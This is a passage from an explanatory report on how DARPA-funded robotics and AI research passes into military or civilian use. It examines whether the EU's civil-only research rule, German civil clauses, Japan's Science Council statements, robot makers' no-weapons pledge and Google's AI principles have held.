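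One large military order can pay for a production line, while a company selling to fire brigades has to persuade thousands of small customers one by one. This difference alone could lead a company to sell a rescue robot to the armed forces, even if everyone who worked on it hoped to help earthquake victims.

The Pentagon's money is hard to get, however. The regional commands that run military operations may want a technology, but the Army, Navy and Air Force control most of the money to buy it. Officials told GAO of several cases in which a command had requested a technology that was ready but no service had budgeted for it. For one such system, the Joint Fires Network, it was unclear which service should take the lead. Even when a service agrees, almost two years can pass between the proposal and the money.

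Some civilian customers are also rich. Google could afford to work on driverless cars for years before they carried a paying passenger, and an energy company can justify an expensive robot if it prevents a shutdown. The customers with money wanted taxis and factory inspections, which helps explain why the civilian uses of DARPA's robots have been mostly commercial.

If a technology has no customer, its funder can also give it away, as DARPA did with Memex, but this works only as long as someone pays to maintain it.

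### Who owns the company

Companies and universities usually keep the patents on what they invent with US government money, while the government gets a free license to use the inventions for its own purposes. The license does not require a company to develop a product or sell it to the Army. The company's owner therefore has a lot of influence over who gets the technology once a program ends.

Boston Dynamics turned away from the Pentagon under Google and toward industrial customers under SoftBank. The carmaker Hyundai has controlled it since 2021, so car factories are an obvious place for the new Atlas robot. Overland AI's founders still run the company, and they went straight to the Army and Marine Corps. Neither path followed from the aims DARPA first announced.

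A new owner can also end a use, as happened with Cruise's robot taxis and the Jibbigo translation app. Owners change their minds too, as Google has about military work.

### Wars and changes of policy

A war brings urgent tasks and the money to deal with them. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the Pentagon put more emphasis on programs that could get technology to troops within about two years. One supplied bases in Afghanistan with surveillance cameras and sensors mounted on towers and tethered balloons.

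Most of these fast programs accepted only fairly mature technology, because there was no time to develop anything new. So in a war, armed forces tend to buy what earlier research has brought to the prototype stage, whatever its original purpose. PackBot had reached that stage by 2001. DARPA had always meant it for soldiers, but the armed forces would hardly have needed thousands of them without the roadside bombs in Iraq. A rescue robot at the same stage would have been just as available to the armed forces.

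A policy change can close a market just as quickly. The closing of USAID probably ended the only known regular use of World Modelers. Military programs are also at risk. In June 2025 the Pentagon proposed canceling the Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve, one of its three prototyping programs, because it was no longer a priority for senior leaders. It did so even though 19 of the program's 23 projects in fiscal 2023 had counted as successful transitions.

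The time between a program's launch and the technology's first regular use is usually long enough for a war, a new government or both. No program manager can foresee these events when writing the announcement.

### Would a visible customer have been a better guide?

If demand matters as much as GAO thought, an outsider could ignore the stated aim and ask whether anyone with money was likely to want the result. In the table, a "paying user" is an organization that had the task and a budget for it when the program began.

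| Case | Paying user visible at launch? | What happened | Correct prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics Challenge | No: rescue services had the task but too little money | No documented use | Yes |
| Driverless contests | Yes: the Army | Robot taxis; no documented military use | No |
| LS3 | Yes: the Marine Corps | Marines rejected it; industry and police use its successor | No |
| LORELEI | No: DARPA named no relief agency as a user | No documented use | Yes |
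| Memex | Yes: prosecutors, though DARPA gave them the tools free | Prosecutors used it regularly | Yes |

This method correctly predicts the use in three of the five cases. The stated aims do so only for Memex, because in the other four cases the users DARPA had in mind are not known to have adopted the results.

The difference means little because it rests on hindsight ratings of only five well-known cases. Several ratings are also debatable, and anyone who knows the results can easily find reasons for the rating that fits them. Prosecutors never had to pay for Memex, so a strict rater would enter "no" and count it as a miss. An intelligence agency might have been a paying user of LORELEI from the start and could be using it in secret. In the driverless contests, the Army was arguably never a real customer because it was already paying other contractors for robotic vehicles.

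In both misses, a military customer had a real need and a large budget, but the machines weren't good enough for the job. GAO's fourth factor, meeting clear technical goals, may therefore matter as much as demand, but nobody can check it when a program launches. The civilian customers arrived later and wanted an easier job done, such as driving on mapped streets or carrying a camera around a factory.

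In these five cases, the lack of a paying user predicted the outcome better than the presence of one, because neither program without a paying user led to a documented use. This pattern doesn't hold for all of DARPA's programs, since PAL led to Siri even though no phone company was waiting for a voice assistant in 2003.

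## Do civilian-only rules and no-weapons pledges hold?

A stated civilian aim doesn't forbid military use, so an army would break no rule by adopting a robot that DARPA announced for disaster relief. Some funders, universities and companies have explicitly ruled out military research or weapons. The value of such a commitment depends on what it forbids, who can enforce it and how long it lasts. Most of the commitments described here seem to have held while they were in force, but they cover less than their names suggest, and several have been weakened since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

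### The European Union's civil-only rule

Projects funded by Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research programme for 2021 to 2027, must have "an exclusive focus on civil applications". The two previous programmes had the same rule. In 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a looser rule requiring a focus on civil uses, but not an exclusive one. The European Parliament and the member states insisted on the strict wording.

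In the European Commission's *Explanatory note on "exclusive focus on civil applications"*, written for the previous programme, Horizon 2020, officials explained that only a project's objective decides whether it qualifies. Defense research institutes can therefore be partners, and institutes from Britain, Sweden and Norway had taken part in earlier civil projects. A project on explosives can also qualify. Teams may even develop dual-use technology if the work is "fully motivated by, and limited to civil applications".

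Under Horizon 2020, applicants ticked a box and described their civil focus in the section on objectives. Evaluators and Commission staff read that section and could reject the proposal. The procedure is now similar, according to the European Commission's *Guidance note — Research with an exclusive focus on civil applications* (2021). Applicants confirm that their research is exclusively civil and that they will obtain any export licenses they need. Reviewers check the civil focus when they judge the science, and the Commission can check again during the project.

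Suppose a team proposes a robot that searches collapsed buildings for survivors. Under a civil-only rule, the team can get funding if the robot is for fire brigades, but not if the same robot is for clearing enemy bunkers. After the project ends, the team may offer the robot to an army, because the rule covers the project and not later uses of its results. Export controls, which are a separate body of law, may still limit sales abroad, but they do not stop a sale to the team's own government.

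When the Commission prepared Horizon 2020, it did not expect the program's results to stay civilian, and it promised to evaluate how they "could benefit also defence and security industrial capabilities".

A European applicant with a general-purpose technology can probably describe it in civilian terms as easily as the Pentagon could describe research in military terms under the Mansfield Amendment. But a project has to do roughly what its proposal promised, so the civilian-only rule still influences what a team builds and tests for the next few years.

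### Robots at the border

The ROBORDER project (2017–2021) received about €8 million from Horizon 2020. Its partners, which included police and border authorities, wanted drones, ground robots and unmanned boats to patrol borders together and alert officers to smuggling or illegal crossings.

The Intercept, an American news site, reported in 2019 that critics saw the project as a step toward military robots. One critic was Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons. A machine that can find and follow people across open country would also be useful to an army, and someone could later arm it.

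ROBORDER nevertheless fitted the civilian-only rule, because the EU treats border policing as a civil task. The Commission's guidance allows navies to join research on maritime surveillance, since some navies also fight crime and rescue people at sea. A navy could therefore help develop a patrol drone for its civil duties and later apply what it learned to its military ones.

There is no documented case of anyone arming ROBORDER's robots. The dispute was mostly about the meaning of "civil". A rule that excludes only military purposes does not protect someone who objects to the surveillance of migrants.

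### How the EU opened its research money to defense

In spring 2025 the European Commission wanted to spend part of Horizon Europe's budget on dual-use and defense work. Kurt Deketelaere, who heads a league of research-intensive universities, objected that such spending would be "illegal under the current legal framework" (Mitchell 2025). The Commission was already planning to have the law changed. Horizon Europe's civilian-only rule had therefore constrained the funder itself, whereas no statement of DARPA's aims has constrained DARPA.

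The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653*, in force since December 23, 2025, creates a "targeted exception" to the civilian-only rule for the European Innovation Council (EIC) Accelerator, the part of Horizon Europe that backs young companies with risky products. The Accelerator's ordinary support may now go to innovations with potential dual uses, provided they also advance a civilian use. Its scheme for growing companies may fund critical defense technologies outright. The civilian-only rule still applies to the rest of Horizon Europe's civil research.

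In June 2026, the Commission changed the EIC's work programme to allow funding for dual-use technology. Science|Business' *Starting this month, the EU innovation agency can support dual-use* describes a new €100 million defense scheme as the first of its kind under Horizon Europe. According to The Brussels Times' *EU innovation funding shifts gears, backs defence, dual-use tech development*, companies with dual-use products can apply for grants of up to €2.5 million and much larger investments, and AI and robotics are among the eligible fields. The defense scheme is roughly a thousandth of Horizon Europe's seven-year budget.

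The next programme, for 2028 to 2034, may largely abandon the principle. Research ministers said in September 2025 that they would accept dual-use projects "in a limited and reasoned way", according to Agence Europe's *European ministers in favour of implementing dual-use projects in Horizon Europe programme*. Member states went further in June 2026, when they agreed on a text that makes "dual-use by design" a general principle of the whole programme (Council of the EU, *Horizon Europe Package*, 2026). Some calls would be only for dual-use technologies, and teams could also propose dual-use work in open calls. According to a covering note from the Council, the EIC could also support defense-focused innovation, up to a capped share of the innovation budget.

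None of this is law yet. The Parliament's industry and research committee adopted its position on November 10, 2026, by 67 votes to 1 with 18 abstentions. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026) reports that the full Parliament still has to approve it, and talks can't start until the member states have a complete mandate, including funding levels. The Parliament was still debating the long-term budget in late November, according to the European Parliament's *Plenary round-up* (2026). The civil-only rule, with its December 2025 exception, stays in force until a new law replaces it.

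### German civil clauses

About 70 German universities now have a civil clause, a written commitment to do research only for civilian or peaceful purposes. The University of Bremen's academic senate adopted an early one in 1986, when it rejected any participation in research with military uses or aims. Some clauses exclude military research, while others only commit the university to peace in general terms.

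A university that wants to enforce its clause can set up a committee to examine doubtful projects or refuse to sign a contract. It may not be able to stop a professor who disagrees, because Germany's constitution protects the freedom of research. Most clauses name no penalty. They also have the same weakness as the EU's rule, because they cover work at the university but not what a company or an army does with a published result.

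The record is hard to judge because nobody keeps a full list of military contracts at German universities. In 2013 reporters from the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung found that at least 22 German universities and research institutes had received money from the US Defense Department since 2000, more than $10 million in all. Many of these institutions had no civil clause and some of the work was basic research, so the total is not a count of broken promises. Before the reporters' investigation, though, outsiders could hardly have known whether a university was keeping its clause.

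German state governments can impose or remove such requirements without the universities' consent. Bremen has required its public universities to adopt civil clauses since 2015. North Rhine-Westphalia wrote a duty to contribute to peace into its university law in 2014, and a new government removed it in 2019.

Bavaria has gone furthest in opposing civilian-only rules. Its law to promote the German armed forces, in effect since August 2024, forbids universities to restrict their research to civilian uses. It also directs them to cooperate with the armed forces, and the state can compel them to when national security requires it. The ban was mainly preventive because Bavaria's universities had no such restrictions, known as civil clauses, to repeal. A teachers' union and peace groups challenged the law in Bavaria's constitutional court in 2025, partly on the ground that it violates academic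 freedom. Opponents of civil clauses have long argued that those also violate academic freedom.

### Japan's research fund and the Science Council

The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, declared in 1950 and 1967 that scientists should not do research for war. For decades, most universities avoided military work. In 2015 Japan's defense ministry opened a fund for basic research that might later be useful in defense equipment. Universities, companies and public institutes could apply, and the ministry promised they could publish their results. The fund's budget grew from ¥300 million in 2015 to ¥11 billion in 2017.

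In March 2017 the council responded with a statement reaffirming its two earlier declarations. The council argued that the fund gave the government too much influence over research, because the ministry chose projects with future equipment in mind and had its own officials follow their progress. It asked universities to set up their own reviews of research that might have military uses, but it did not forbid anyone to apply to the fund and had no power to do so.

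Hokkaido University was already receiving money from the fund for research on reducing friction between a ship's hull and water. It withdrew from the project in 2018, citing the council's statement. This is unusually direct evidence that a statement without legal force can change what a university does.

The number of applications gives a more mixed picture.

| Year | Applications from universities |
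|---|---|
| 2015 | 58 |
| 2016 | 23 |
| 2017 | 22 |
| 2018 | 12 |
| 2024 | 44 |
| 2025 | 123 |

Applications fell most a year before the statement. Public controversy over the fund had already begun, and the ministry had chosen only nine projects in the first round, so some researchers may have decided that applying was not worth the effort. The statement probably contributed to the later decline and helped keep applications low for several years. By 2025, however, universities were submitting about twice as many applications as when the fund opened.

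The council has softened its tone. In 2022 its president at the time, Takaaki Kajita, wrote to the government that it had become difficult to separate dual-use research cleanly from other research. The council denied that this changed its position, and it does not appear to have withdrawn the 2017 statement. Under a June 2025 law, the council is to become a separate corporation instead of a state body in October 2026. Many of its members opposed the change as a threat to its independence.

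### Six robot makers and their pledge

On October 6, 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other organizations published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. The other signers were Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids; ANYbotics, the Swiss maker of ANYmal; Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian maker of wheeled robots; Open Robotics, which develops free robot software; and Unitree, a Chinese maker of inexpensive robot dogs.

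The signers promised not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software that runs them, and not to help others do so. They said they would review how customers intended to use the robots "when possible", and look into technical features that might make arming the robots harder. They also wrote that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use for defense and law enforcement.

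The letter permits many kinds of sales to militaries. A signer could sell an army a robot for carrying supplies, inspecting a base or scouting a building. Boston Dynamics could keep selling Spot to police. On a strict reading of "general-purpose", a signer could also build a robot designed from the start as a weapon.

Nobody outside the companies can enforce the pledge, though a company can write it into its sales contracts. Boston Dynamics forbids customers to use its robots as weapons. In 2023 it supported a Massachusetts bill that would have made arming robots illegal for most people, with exceptions for the military and its contractors. Such a law would apply even to companies that never signed the pledge.

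No signer of the no-weapons pledge is known to have armed one of its own robots since 2022, but other people have armed robots that look like Unitree's. US Marines tested a rocket launcher on one in 2023, and Chinese soldiers displayed a robot dog carrying an automatic rifle at an exercise with Cambodia in May 2024. Unitree has denied selling to China's armed forces, which may be true, since anyone can buy its cheaper models from a dealer. Signers pledged to review customers' intentions, but such reviews can do little to control how people use a robot that sells online for a few thousand dollars.

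Open Robotics has even less control over how its technology is used, because anyone can freely copy and change its best-known product, the Robot Operating System. The US Army was supporting a military version years before the letter.

Companies that did not sign the letter have gone ahead with weapons. In 2021, before the letter, Ghost Robotics let another company mount a rifle on one of its robot dogs at an Army trade show. In 2024 the US Army tested one of the company's dogs with a gun turret in Saudi Arabia. Foundation, which promotes its humanoid robots for war, started two years after the letter. An army that wants an armed robot can therefore buy one from a company that did not sign, though it may not be the best available.

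### Google's changes of policy

Some of the eight robotics companies that Google bought in 2013 had ties to the Pentagon. Boston Dynamics still had contracts for Atlas and the robot mule LS3. Google said it would honor existing military contracts but did not plan to become a military contractor. It largely kept to this. Schaft gave up its DARPA funding, Boston Dynamics finished its work on LS3, and in 2017 Google agreed to sell Boston Dynamics to SoftBank.

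Google published AI principles in June 2018, after its employees protested against Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone video project. The company promised not to develop weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms".

In the same announcement, Google said it would continue to work with the armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue. The words "principal purpose" left unclear whether the pledge covered general tools, such as image recognition, that an army might use to find targets as well as for other tasks.

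In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its AI principles. In 2022 it accepted a share of the successor contract alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Some employees protested against Project Nimbus, a 2021 contract to supply cloud services to Israel's government. Google replied that the contract was not aimed at military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. Outsiders could not check this because Google interpreted its own principles and published few details.

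On February 4, 2025, Google revised its AI principles and removed the list of applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but does not mention weapons, which the old list had ruled out. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google a contract worth up to $200 million for advanced AI, and gave similar contracts to three competitors. In December 2025 it made Google's Gemini the first model on a new AI platform for its staff. Neither deal proves that Google makes weapons.

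Google's weapons clause lasted less than seven years, less time than many DARPA technologies have taken to reach the field. Once the clause ended in 2025, Google could use models and methods developed under it in 2019 for weapons work. Engineers who had joined the company because of the clause could resign, but they could not withdraw the work they had already done.

### Rules and pledges compared with a stated aim

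| Commitment | What it rules out | Who can enforce it | How long it binds | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's stated civilian aims | Nothing | Nobody | Not at all | Often shaped the tests, rarely the later users |
| Horizon's civil-only rule | Projects with a military objective | The Commission | Until the project ends | In force, with an exception since 2025 |
| German civil clauses | Military research, in varying terms | The university | Until the university or the state changes it | Compliance largely unknown; banned in Bavaria |
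| Japan's 2017 statement | Nothing outright | Universities, if they choose | No end date | One known withdrawal; applications later reached a record |
| Robot makers' letter | Arming the signers' general-purpose robots | Each signer | As long as the signer wishes | No known breach by a signer; others armed similar robots |
| Google's weapons clause | AI mainly meant to injure people | Google | 2018 to 2025 | Google gave up some contracts, then the clause |

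Unlike a stated aim, even the weaker commitments gave people a text to cite when they objected, as Hokkaido University and Google's employees did. The EU's rule is the strongest because EU funding depends on following it and only new legislation can change it. But none of the six commitments lets researchers decide who may use their results ten years later.

### Are such rules worth having?

The best argument for civilian-only rules is that they affect who can take part. When the EU opened the Accelerator to dual-use work, it also let the Commission deny some of that funding to companies that are based outside the EU or under foreign control. Support for critical defense technologies is limited to companies in the EU, Ukraine and a few closely associated countries, and foreign-owned companies face further conditions. Science|Business reported that René Repasi, one of the two MEPs in charge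 of the next programme, warned that dual-use research could bring secrecy requirements and limits on researchers from other countries. A civilian-only rule avoids most of these restrictions, so a Brazilian or Indian roboticist can more easily join a project.

The rules also affect what gets built first. A team that has promised a tool for fire brigades will test it in smoke and rubble. If an army wants the tool later, someone has to pay to convert it, as DARPA did for off-road driving. Conversion delays military use, but the delay is shorter when the technology is general. Software that recognizes people in video, for example, needs little change before a soldier can use it.

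EUA (2026), the association that represents European universities, wants most EU research to remain civilian. It asked for clearly marked dual-use calls with strong safeguards, instead of making dual use a principle across the whole programme. Marked calls would at least let researchers know when they were applying for dual-use funding. The association also opposes defense-only projects at the European Innovation Council.

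Critics answer that Europe can no longer keep civilian and military research separate. In the 2025 law, the Parliament and the member states argued that Russia's war had made more defense research urgent, that small defense companies struggle to find private money, and that existing programs were too slow and inflexible to help them. The civil-only rule never stopped the EU from paying for military research, because it has a separate European Defence Fund. But that fund could not directly buy a share of a growing company, as the EIC can. The European Science-Media Hub's *Europe's dual-use challenge* (2026) reports that a forthcoming study also recommends considering giving dual-use technologies priority in the next long-term budget.

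Nobody has counted the useful military technologies that Europe lacks because the old rule barred them from civil funding, and some of the rejected teams surely found money elsewhere. The argument that the rule held back military capability is more convincing for start-ups with few other investors than for large arms companies, which have governments as customers.

Critics also point out that pledges tend to be dropped when a war or a large contract makes them hard to keep, which is when they would matter most. How quickly a pledge or rule can be changed depends on who has to agree. Google's leaders could delete the weapons clause by themselves. The Commission needed the consent of the Parliament and the member states to change Horizon Europe, and getting an exception for one part of the programme took most of a year. Universities had time to object in public but did not have enough support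 to stop the change.
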